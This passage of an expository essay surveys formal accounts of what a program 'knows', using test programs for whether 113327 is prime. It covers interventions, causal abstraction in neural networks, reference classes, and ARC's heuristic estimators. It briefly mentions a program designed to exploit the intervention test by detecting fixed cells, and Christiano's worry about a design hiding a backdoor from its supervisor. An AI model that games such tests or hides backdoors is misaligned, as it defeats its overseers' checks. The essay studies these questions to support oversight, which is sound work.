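Both obstacles arise for the test programs. We could draw a node for "113327 is composite", with an arrow to TRIAL's output and none to CONSTANT's. Overwriting the node then makes TRIAL return 0 while CONSTANT still returns 1, as intended, but only because we drew the arrows to match the verdicts.

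A more detailed graph leads to the opposite conclusion about TRIAL. Suppose the graph has a node for each possible factor. The node "7 divides 113327", for example, has one arrow to "113327 is composite" and another to the remainder that TRIAL gets when it divides by 7. These arrows seem reasonable, since a number is composite *because* it has factors. But an intervention on "113327 is composite" cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the factors as they are. All of TRIAL's remainders stay the same, so it still returns 1.

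We could overwrite one of the factor nodes instead. We would then have to choose a factor, although for TRIAL any choice from 2 to 336 gives 0. For FERMAT, we would also need a rule for what remainder 2¹¹³³²⁶ leaves on division by 113327 if 7 divides 113327, and the real rules of arithmetic don't supply one.

Experiments can settle such disputes in an ordinary causal model. If someone sets off the alarm with the test button and no smoke appears, the alarm does not cause smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Pearl with explaining how to find causal structure from observation and experiment, and say that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Nobody can overwrite "113327 is composite" in an experiment and check whether the factors change.

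### Overwriting a cell while the program runs

Anyone can overwrite a running program's variables. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) uses this to define conditionals exactly. Its model consists of a Turing machine and the contents of the machine's tape, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. An intervention sets some of these cells and holds them fixed for the whole run, so later instructions to change them have no effect. "If α were so, β would be so" is true if β holds on the final tape of every halting run of the altered machine. α must be a list of cells and their values, such as "cell 12 is 0", so it can't be a mathematical claim such as "113327 is composite".

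This definition gives a weaker logic than the standard accounts of counterfactuals. On those accounts, if B and C would both be true given A, then C would be true given A and B. Ibeling and Icard describe two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. If Alf got into trouble, each would see nobody there and set off. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already on her way, Cam would stay at home. Labelling every event with a time would remove the conflict, but Ibeling and Icard think this is too much to require in every case.

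Timing matters for TRIAL too. If TRIAL stores each new remainder in the same cells as the last one, holding those cells at 0 makes the first division, by 2, seem exact. To suppose that only the division by 7 is exact, we need a version of TRIAL that keeps each remainder in its own cells. Holding the counter that lists the divisors at 8 causes a different problem, because TRIAL then divides by 8 for ever. No run stops, so every conditional with that supposition is true, just as every counterpossible is true according to vacuism.

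If we choose the cells sensibly, the programs give these results. Here, TABLE stores its list as a million bits, with a 1 for each prime.

| Program | What we overwrite | Output | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | The remainder on division by 7, from 4 to 0 | 0 | Knows |
| TABLE | The bit for 113327, from 1 to 0 | 0 | Disputed |
| FERMAT | The final remainder, from 1 to 2 | 0 | Very probably knows |
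| LASTDIGIT | The last digit, from 7 to 5 | 0 | Has weak evidence |
| Returns 1 on 113327, otherwise runs TRIAL | The remainder on division by 7, set to 0 | 1 | Does not know |
| CONSTANT | Nothing | 1 | Does not know |

The program with the special case returns 1 before it checks any remainder, so overwriting a remainder doesn't change its output. CONSTANT's only cell holds its output. Overwriting the output cell would make any program return 0, so we have to exclude it.

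LASTDIGIT gets the same result as TRIAL because the method cannot represent weak evidence. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the definition to programs that make random choices and gives each conditional a probability. That does not help here, since neither FERMAT nor LASTDIGIT makes random choices.

### When two programs always agree

TRIAL and the program with the special case give the same output on every number but get different verdicts. This seems right if knowledge depends on how a program reaches its answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a similar example. Two circuits each receive two pairs of symbols and report whether the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks each pair separately and compares the results. The other checks the first pair but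 works out its final answer directly from all four symbols. The circuits always give the same answer, but only the first has a part that checks the second pair.

On the other hand, some differences between programs seem too trivial to affect what they know. If TRIAL did each division three times and accepted the majority result, overwriting one remainder would no longer change the output, so the more careful program would fail the test. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, might also remove the divisions. If it finds that TRIAL will only ever receive 113327, it might do the divisions itself and leave only the instruction "return 1", which turns the program into CONSTANT without the user noticing. Even the verdict on TABLE depends on where its list is stored. If the list is part of the machine's fixed rules instead of being on the tape, Ibeling and Icard's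 definition gives us no cell to overwrite.

Christiano's purpose is also a reason not to rely on these differences. If two programs propose the same computer design with the same hidden backdoor, the supervisor needs to know about the backdoor in both cases.

The compiler's case is less worrying than it looks, because we could attribute the calculation to the compiler, just as we could attribute TABLE's answers to whoever made its list. The program that divides three times is more of a problem. We could overwrite all three copies of the remainder, but only if we know that they are copies of one result. The test therefore depends on what the cells stand for, as well as on what happens when we overwrite them.

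A program designed to exploit the test shows this more clearly. In one of their proofs, Ibeling and Icard use programs that change a cell and check whether the change took effect, which reveals whether someone is holding the cell fixed. Similarly, a program could write 1 in a cell, read the cell back, and return 1 if it still contains 1 and 0 otherwise. Normally it returns 1 on every number, but it returns 0 if we hold the cell at 0. It does as well as TRIAL on the overwriting test, although its cell has nothing to do with 113327.

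### Finding variables in a neural network

Researchers face the same question when they try to find out how a neural network works. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, layer by layer, until it reaches an output. The intermediate numbers have no labels. A researcher who suspects that the network follows some simple algorithm may look for where it stores the algorithm's variables.

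*Causal abstraction* is a standard for claims that a network implements an algorithm. It requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's, and from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. If someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result, they must get the same result as if they had made the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that.

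In a common test, the network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether the pairs are alike, as in the circuits above. The suspected algorithm has one variable for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches". A researcher runs the network on an input where both pairs match, and replaces the part of its state that supposedly stores the first variable with the same part from a run where the objects in the first pair differ. The algorithm would now output "not alike". The swap succeeds if the network does too, and the proportion of swaps that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

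The stored variable need not be a particular group of numbers. Geiger and colleagues report that, in one network trained on this task, no set of individual numbers matched the algorithm's variables. They found the variables after applying a rotation, which re-expresses a layer's numbers as mixtures of one another. Most research in this area allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

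*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that without such a limit, the standard rules out almost nothing. If a network solves a task and meets a few other conditions, then any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of it under some map. One main condition is that no layer loses information about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from the network's state. The other is that at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some state, so the map can always insert a state that gives the output the algorithm requires. The remaining conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

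The theorem proves only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did worse in the last of a small network's three layers, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer easy to find there. For the suspected algorithm, non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. With the most complex map, accuracy passed 80% even on untrained networks with random settings. But for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50%, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

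They found the same thing in language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The suspected algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the models tested, only the larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

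### When the map does the work

Christiano required that a procedure for ascribing beliefs not do the difficult computation itself. An unrestricted map can break this rule. Suppose someone claims that the program with the special case follows TRIAL's algorithm even on 113327. To "set the remainder on division by 7 to 0", their map could replace the number in the program's memory with 113330 before the first instruction reads it. The program would then return 0, as it would if the claim were true. But the map has to encode the fact that 113330 is composite, and the program has still done no work on 113327.

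The theorem does not apply to CONSTANT, which fails at the task and has no internal state that leads to 0. So even unrestricted maps cannot make CONSTANT look like TRIAL. But they could undermine the other distinction, between programs that are right on every number and programs that have worked out the answer.

One response is to limit how much computation the map may do. Reading a remainder from TRIAL's memory takes almost none, while the map for the program with the special case needs its own way of finding composite numbers. But there is no obvious place to set the limit. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's layers. A powerful probe may learn to compute the answer instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe could memorise, or preferring probes with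 short descriptions, but never agreed on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

Allowing only linear maps would be a clear limit, but it may miss things a network stores. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's position by the size of a quantity instead of its direction. Linear maps cannot capture this arrangement. They also say nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so the limit may matter less in practice.

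Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a new version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They accept this conclusion for networks, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives someone complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think such a claim can be true without explaining anything. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child uses the two-step algorithm to say whether pairs of shapes and faces are alike, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces. A map that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions.

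Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when a map they trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with entirely different names. They describe their theorem's maps as an extreme form of overfitting that fits only the known cases. However, many of their trained maps worked on new inputs of the same kind, including maps for untrained networks, so testing a map on similar cases is not enough to rule out a bad one.

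Prediction helps with LASTDIGIT. If we take its last digit to stand for whether the number is prime, we will be wrong about 9, 21 and many others. But prediction does not help with the special-case program, because TRIAL's algorithm predicts that program's output on every number. To tell that program from TRIAL, we would have to predict what happens when someone alters them, and we would again need to know which alterations count.

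It is also unclear what FERMAT's variable means. Geiger and colleagues hold that a variable represents something only if it could misrepresent it. On 341, FERMAT gets a remainder of 1 and wrongly returns 1. The remainder is mistaken about 341 if it stands for "this number is prime", but correct if it stands for "this number passes Fermat's test", and the second description fits FERMAT perfectly. To say that FERMAT believes 341 is prime, we have to prefer the first description, which is simpler but fits less well. Geiger and colleagues think this can be reasonable, for instance when a larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and corrects them. The choice then depends on FERMAT's users as well as its code.

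### Doing without false mathematics

Jessica Taylor argues that we should stop looking for a theory of logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X, although it felt it could have taken action Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, its belief seems to require a world in which A outputs Y, but no such world is coherent. Taylor says that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and that reasoning about them eventually reaches a contradiction. She accepts that this refutes the idea only if there is another way to make sense of the robot's choice, and she offers two.

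Under Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before the robot acts, it does not know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each option. Once it has worked out that A outputs X, those questions no longer have useful answers. Taylor mainly objects that this view makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because the two may know different things. The view also has a problem with spurious proofs of the kind that made an agent take five dollars instead of ten.

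Nonrealism implies that the counterfactual in Christiano's test, "had 113327 been composite, TRIAL would have returned 0", makes sense only for someone who has not settled whether the number is prime. What TRIAL knows then depends on who is asking, as it does in the account based on an observer's probabilities.

Taylor came to prefer her second alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any series of observations, and one piece of code cannot produce two policies. So if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been B instead of A, and it would have seen B when it looked. That world is coherent. The drawback is that what the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including what it does later, and a different choice implies that its programmers wrote different code years ago.

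Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would still have to imagine its actual function giving a different output. Taylor avoids this by letting the past change as well, so the predictor would have studied B.

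A commenter objected that such worlds may be too different from ours to guide decisions. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A world where its code makes it go right despite this experience might be a strange one in which going right yields 100, but the agent should not go right for that reason. Taylor replied that a world where a perfect maximiser's fixed code chooses the worse option is even stranger.

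Policy-dependent source code does not apply directly to Christiano's test, because his supposition is about the number, not the program. If TRIAL had returned 0 on 113327, its code would have been different, but we can't judge its actual code from that. The closest equivalent would be to let the input change, so that if "the number TRIAL received" had been composite, it would have been a different number, such as 113328. A world with that input is coherent, like Taylor's worlds, and in it TRIAL returns 0 while CONSTANT returns 1.

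Charlie Steiner suggests keeping the supposition but applying it to a simplified model of the world. Suppose someone asks an agent what would happen if it took an action that its code provably never takes. A naive agent might refuse to answer, say that any answer is true, or imagine a cosmic ray hitting one of its transistors. A more sophisticated agent could answer using a model in which a single node covers the agent taking the action, its code outputting that action, and perhaps its programmers not regarding this as a bug, so that these don't conflict. Steiner thinks people do something like this. An agent good at building approximate models might handle such questions without any special theory, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would be a theory of how to build those models.

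Unlike an approach that relies on an observer's ignorance, this one works even for someone who has done all 335 divisions. That person can use a model of TRIAL that leaves the divisions out, with one node for "the number has a small factor and a division comes out exactly" and an arrow from it to the output. Overwriting that node gives 0. But Steiner does not say which details a model may leave out. If we model the program with the special case but leave out its first instruction, the model also gives 0, and it predicts that program's output correctly on every number.

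## Replacing the single case by many cases

A frequency account of knowledge relies only on ordinary cases, such as TRIAL returning 0 on 113328. It replaces "if 113327 were composite" with "on inputs that are composite". A program then knows that a number is prime to the degree that its output separates primes from composites over some set of inputs, called the *reference class*. Pritchard similarly judged a belief by everything else its method might have produced.

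Near 113327, about 8.6% of whole numbers are prime. LASTDIGIT returns 1 on 40% of numbers this size, including all the primes, so about 21% of the numbers it returns 1 on are prime. CONSTANT returns 1 on every number, so about 8.6% of the numbers it returns 1 on are prime.

For FERMAT, exact counts are available. The composites that pass its test are *base-2 pseudoprimes*, and OEIS's *A055550*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 245 of them below a million. FERMAT also returns 1 on each of the 78,497 odd primes below a million, so 99.7% of its 1s are correct. (A version that asked whether n divides 2ⁿ − 2 would also pass two even composites, 161038 and 215326, which OEIS lists separately. FERMAT returns 0 on every even number.)

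These are the results for the whole numbers from 2 to a million:

| Program | Primes on which it returns 1 | Composites on which it returns 1 | Share of its 1s that are prime | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | 78,498 | 0 | 100% | Knows |
| TABLE | 78,498 | 0 | 100% | Disputed |
| Returns 1 on 113327, otherwise runs TRIAL | 78,498 | 0 | 100% | Does not know |
| FERMAT | 78,497 | 245 | 99.7% | Very probably knows |
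| LASTDIGIT | 78,496 | 321,503 | 19.6% | Has weak evidence |
| CONSTANT | 78,498 | 921,501 | 7.8% | Does not know |

Christiano's "probably" now has a clear meaning. FERMAT returns 0 on 99.97% of the composites, LASTDIGIT on 65% and CONSTANT on none. These figures resemble the observer's probabilities before doing the divisions, because the observer relied on the same counts. But showing that 113327 is prime doesn't change the counts, whereas it turned the observer's conditional probabilities into 0/0.

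### Which numbers belong in the class

The number 113327 belongs to many classes, and the result depends on which one we use. When FERMAT outputs 1, it is correct 98.2% of the time for numbers up to a thousand and 99.9% of the time for numbers up to ten million. Within 126 of 113327, we would expect about 22 primes along with the pseudoprime 113201, so roughly 95% of FERMAT's 1s would be correct.

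Choosing a class by some other property of the number can change the verdict completely. The number 113327 ends in 7, and LASTDIGIT returns 1 on every number that ends in 7, so within that class LASTDIGIT is no better than CONSTANT. 113327 also passes FERMAT's test. Of the numbers below a million that pass, 99.7% are prime, and running FERMAT on them again gives no further information. The smallest class contains only 113327 itself. Since that class has no composites, the proportion of composites on which TRIAL returns 0 is 0/0, and the original difficulty returns.

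Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a person's chance of living to 80 may differ depending on whether we class them as a smoker, a cyclist or a resident of Madrid. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. With people, we have to stop well before a class of one, but with programs we can narrow the class to a single input, because running TRIAL on 113327 gives perfectly reliable statistics about that case.

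Many regard the reference class problem as fatal to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main views of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, also have versions of it. The test programs support his claim, since narrowing the class from all numbers of this size to those that end in 7 has the same effect on LASTDIGIT's score as telling the observer the last digit.

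The number 113327 has obvious neighbours to compare it with, but the Riemann hypothesis does not. This unproved conjecture would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from its predicted value. Suppose a program prints "true" when given the hypothesis. We could compare the hypothesis with other famous conjectures, with other conjectures about primes, or with other claims that have survived a very long search for counterexamples. Some claims in the last class turned out to be false. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit above 1, at least half the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at 906,150,257. Nobody has a principled way to choose among these classes or to count their members.

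Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish finding one individual's probability from making many such predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the second problem but cannot solve the first. A supervisor who has to check thousands of answers may only need to handle the second, but Christiano's question about 113327 is about a single case.

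### Right on every input but one

The program that returns 1 on 113327 and otherwise runs TRIAL has a perfect score in every class. A second program returns 1 on 113201, which is composite, and otherwise runs TRIAL. It makes one mistake below a million, so 99.999% of its 1s are correct. The first program gets the higher score even though it does no divisions when given 113327, while the second does all 335.

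A larger class makes this worse, since a single input counts for less among a billion than among a million. If we let the class grow without limit, we can change a program's output on any finite set of inputs without affecting its score.

That may be acceptable if the inputs arrive at random, but it is dangerous if somebody chooses them. An attacker might choose a composite number that a security program will accept as prime. Christiano's hidden backdoor is another such case, because a computer design could work properly on every input except the one that opens the backdoor.

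### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10:1 odds that the number is composite. You can't test it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. Ruling out 2 doubles the figure, ruling out 3 multiplies it by 3/2, and ruling out 5 multiplies it by 5/4, which gives about 22%, or nearer 24% without rounding to 6% first. You bet that the number is prime and lose, because it is 271 × 28,099.

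Kosoy's theory makes "the best estimate for someone with limited time" exact. It needs a set of strings, such as the primes written in binary, and a probability distribution over questions for each stage k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let χ(x) be 1 if x is in the set and 0 if not. An estimator P takes k and x and outputs a number, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of k. P is *optimal* if, for every other estimator Q with the same kind of time limit,

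E[(P(k, x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the questions at stage k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. Squared error rewards honest probabilities. If 21% of the numbers that an estimator cannot tell apart are prime, it does best by answering 0.21 for all of them.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Kosoy proves that, under certain conditions, about 30% of the strings with an estimate near 0.3 belong to the set. If two sets have no members in common, their estimates add up to an estimate for the combined set. Dividing one estimate by another gives a correct conditional probability as long as the condition is not too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also agree closely on average.

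The theory avoids single sentences by design. Kosoy contrasts "7614829 is prime", which anyone can settle in a predictable time, with "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number, such as 6, is the sum of its smaller divisors). Finding an odd perfect number could take any length of time, and no search can confirm that none exists. A proof would settle the question only for someone certain that the axioms are consistent.

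The definition fails if each stage has only one question. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator must do as well as competing estimators that receive a fixed number of extra bits at each stage. One bit is enough to give a competing estimator the answer, making it equivalent to CONSTANT. The optimal estimator would therefore have to be almost perfect, and no such estimator exists for hard questions.

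Another of Kosoy's theorems comes closer than anything else in this theory to what Christiano wanted. Suppose the best fast estimate of whether a string x belongs to a set M never gets too close to 0. Then the probability that x has some other property, given that x is in M, has a definite value on average, even for strings that are not in M. Kosoy presents this as a way to ask "what if" questions that classical logic makes meaningless.

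For example, let M be a set whose members no fast program can identify better than by guessing. Such sets exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. A slow program that searches exhaustively, then returns 0 on members of M and 1 on everything else, corresponds to TRIAL. Given that x is in M, it returns 0 with probability 1. The theorem extends this value to typical strings outside M, even though the program returns 1 on them. For CONSTANT, the corresponding probability is 0. Both values are the intended ones, and they depend on what no fast program can do, so nobody has to choose an observer.

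The theorem does not apply to 113327. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's algorithm tests primality within the time limit, so the best fast estimate of whether a prime is composite is 0. (By the same standard, the best estimate for the number plate is also 0, not 22%, because the theory allows far more time than someone doing sums in their head has.) Even for a suitable M, a fast program gets no credit, because an estimator can run it and find out what it returns. Since the values are definite only on average, a special case for one string makes no difference.

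### Presuming independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to get probabilities from arguments about a statement itself. If we have probability estimates for two events and know nothing about how the events are related, we treat them as independent and multiply the estimates. We revise the result if someone later points out a connection.

To estimate the chance that 113327 is prime, we could say that a prime p divides a number of this size with probability 1/p and assume that divisibility by different primes is independent. Multiplying (1 − 1/p) over the 67 primes up to 336 gives 9.6%. The true frequency is 8.6%, so the independence assumption is slightly wrong, but the estimate is close and didn't require counting any primes above 336.

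Christiano and colleagues also apply the method to false statements, such as "some fourth power is the sum of two positive fourth powers". If the larger of the two is 6⁴, or 1296, the sum must be one of the 1296 numbers from 1297 to 2592. Six of these have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, with b from 1 to 6, and one, 2401, is a fourth power. If the two properties are independent, the chance that some number has both is about 6/1296, or 0.5%. Combining the chances for every possible value of the larger fourth power gives an estimated 2.8% chance that the statement is true.

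Further arguments change this figure. 2401 − 1296 is 1105, which is not a fourth power, so the case of 6 fails and the total drops to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled up to give others, so the cases are not independent, and allowing for this lowers the total to 1.4%. Other corrections raise it to 2.2%. The revision is far bigger for cubes, where the simple argument gives probability 1 that two positive cubes add up to a cube. A closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the probability falls to 0.

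A *heuristic estimator* would do this mechanically. It is an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and outputs a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments at all. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
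- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- It accepts proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps its estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

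They know of no estimator with all six properties. Logical inductors do not qualify, because they give weight to arguments of this kind only after those arguments have predicted well.

If we had a working heuristic estimator, we could use it for Christiano's test by dividing its estimate for "113327 is composite and TRIAL returns 0" by its estimate for "113327 is composite". An argument that TRIAL finds a factor whenever there is one would make the ratio 1. For the program that reads a digit of π, the ratio would stay at one half because nothing connects the digit with primes. For the program with the special case, an argument based on its first instruction would make the ratio 0.

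But these verdicts depend on which arguments the estimator is given. If the arguments include a proof that 113327 is prime, the third property requires both estimates to be 0, and the ratio is 0/0. Leaving that proof out is much like choosing an observer who has not done the divisions. Someone who selects the arguments can also make an estimate worse using only true facts. For example, learning that 117 is odd makes it seem more likely to be prime, although it equals 9 × 13.

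### Competing with random samples

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has continued the work. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. In its summary of the paper, ARC leaves open how to formalise this requirement.

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Running a program on random inputs gives an estimate of its average output, and most people would measure the frequencies in this section's table this way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimator should do at least as well as sampling in the same time by working from the program's structure. ARC calls such an estimator "mechanistic" but has not formally defined the word. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator does not rely on the assumption that unchecked outputs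 resemble checked ones.

A researcher at ARC illustrates this in a 2026 overview with the problem of estimating an average. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check a thousand numbers at random and 600 have the value +1, sampling gives an average of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator might instead start from the presumption that the values are balanced and unrelated to one another, and so treat the unchecked values as averaging 0. The thousand checked values add up to 200, so its estimate is 200 divided by 2³⁰, which is almost 0. No one has proved that the values are unrelated in this way, but it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC expects that whenever such a presumption fails, some argument explains the failure and could be used to correct the estimate.

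ARC's first version of its goal allowed the estimator a short explanation of the program as a hint. This did not work, because the explanation could simply state the right answer. ARC therefore gave the program M a second input, a randomly chosen context c, and required accuracy only on average over contexts. If G(c) is the estimate for context c, and the estimator has enough time for 1/ε² runs of M, the requirement is

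E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The right side is the average squared error of sampling. ARC explains that it cannot require accuracy for every c, because c might be the code of an arbitrary program, which the explanation cannot describe in advance. As in Kosoy's theory, a single case is trivial if the answer is supplied in advance, and the remedy is to average over many cases. If c is the number 113327 and M is TRIAL, there is no random input x left to average over, so the variance is 0. The estimator can just run TRIAL.

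ARC reported in 2025 that it had matched sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported significantly better estimates than sampling gives for the average output of wide neural networks with random settings. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms, according to its list of posts. Few people outside ARC work on this. *Heuristic explanations*, a survey page, estimates that the whole area has between one and ten full-time researchers, and lists a 2025 study of wide neural networks by John Dunbar.

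None of these algorithms assigns a value to a single false statement. Christiano's test still needs figures like the 2.8% for fourth powers, which people worked out by hand, choosing which connections to take into account. The recent successes are with random objects, which have little structure to find. ARC admits in its 2026 overview that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of a problem where the estimator has to receive and use a description of special structure. TRIAL's output depends on this kind of structure, since an estimator that assumed TRIAL's 335 remainders were unrelated to whether 113327 is prime would give TRIAL no more credit than CONSTANT.

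## Knowledge as what a system can do with a fact

Someone who knows whether it is raining can take an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones. Someone who doesn't know can take it every day or never, but can't make the choice depend on the rain. Scott Garrabrant's *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018) bases a definition of knowledge on this difference. Under this definition, what an agent knows depends on which ways of acting are open to it, not on what it believes or how it came to believe it.

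An agent faces one environment e from a set E and takes an action from a set A. A *policy* is a function from E to A, so it gives an action for every environment. P is the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A *fact* is a function φ from E to a set F of values, such as "raining" and "dry". Suppose someone picks a policy c(f) from P for each value f of the fact. These choices combine into one conditional policy:

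p(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

Suppose we choose a policy from the set P for each value the fact could take. We can combine these into a conditional policy, which looks up the fact's value in environment e and does what the policy chosen for that value would do. The agent knows the fact if every conditional policy built this way is also in P.

For example, an agent might receive either 113327 or 113328 and have to return 1 or 0. The fact is whether the number it receives is prime. Four policies are conceivable:

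| Policy | Output on 113327 (prime) | Output on 113328 (composite) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 |

An agent with only "Always 1" and "Always 0" does not know the fact, because choosing "Always 1" for primes and "Always 0" for composites gives "Correct", which is not in its P. An agent with all four policies knows the fact. But an agent with every policy except "Reversed" does not, because choosing "Always 0" for primes and "Always 1" for composites gives "Reversed". Garrabrant notes the oddity that an agent could lose knowledge by committing in advance not to follow certain policies.

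### Why an agent cannot know what it will do

If the agent is part of its environment, its action is also a fact about the environment. Garrabrant proves that the agent cannot know this fact as long as it has a real choice. Suppose P contains "always do a" and "always do b". If the agent knew its action, it could combine these into a policy that does b in environments where the agent does a, and a in all others. No agent can carry out that policy, so it is not in P.

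This result is part of the definition's appeal for decision theory. The agent that took five dollars instead of ten went wrong because it had a proof of its action before it decided. Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent that knows its action no longer has a choice to make.

A reader asked why anyone would define knowledge through decisions, since the two seemed a poor fit. The reply gave the example of a world where people can do magic if and only if they believe they can. They ought to believe it, but only a theory that puts decisions before beliefs can recommend this. Another reader objected that decision theory should cover only worlds where outcomes depend on what people do, not on their internal states. If outcomes can also depend on internal states, then for any theory there could be a world that penalizes people for using it, so no theory is best.

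Knowledge about knowledge is also hard to represent. The example with two numbers has four policies and therefore sixteen possible sets P. A fact about which set the agent has could take up to sixteen values, but there are only two environments.

### Partial knowledge

Garrabrant also describes agents that can make some use of a fact without fully knowing it. In his example, the fact can be any whole number from 1 to 4, and the agent's action has two parts, a or b followed by c or d.

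- The agent may know only whether the value is odd or even.
- It may have a signal that is sometimes blank but otherwise gives the right value.
- It may have a signal that gives the wrong value in a few environments.
- It may learn the value between the two parts of its action. It can then combine policies according to the value, provided that they agree on the first part.
- It may learn the value only if it starts with a.
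- It may have time to work out whether the value is odd, or whether it is greater than 2, but not both.

An agent with time for only one calculation most closely resembles a bounded reasoner. It has all the policies of an agent that knows only whether the value is odd, and others besides. Those extra policies are why it does not fully know whether the value is odd. For odd values, we could choose a policy that depends on whether the value is greater than 2, and for even values a different policy of that kind, but the agent would need both calculations to carry out the combination.

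Suppose an agent runs one of the test programs on whatever number it receives and acts on the output. With TRIAL, it knows whether the number is prime. With FERMAT, it has a signal that is occasionally wrong. With LASTDIGIT, an output of 0 shows that a number above 5 is composite, while 1 leaves the question open. With CONSTANT, the agent learns nothing. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend only on the outputs, as with frequencies, so the program that returns 1 on 113327 and otherwise runs TRIAL lets the agent do exactly what TRIAL does.

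### Agents with only one policy

Each test program has less freedom than an agent that uses it, because its code is fixed and its P contains only one policy. Any conditional policy built from a single policy is that same policy, so by this definition every test program knows every fact, including whether it is raining. Garrabrant noticed this for an agent that can take only one action.

In the comments, a reader proposed asking whether the agent can *demonstrate* that it knows the fact. For any two values of the fact, there must be an environment with one value, an environment with the other, and a policy in P that acts differently in the two. CONSTANT fails, but LASTDIGIT passes because it returns 1 on 113327 and 0 on 113328. A program that returns 1 on 9 and 0 on everything else also passes. Every program whose output varies passes, because a program that gave every prime the same output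 as every composite would give every number the same output.

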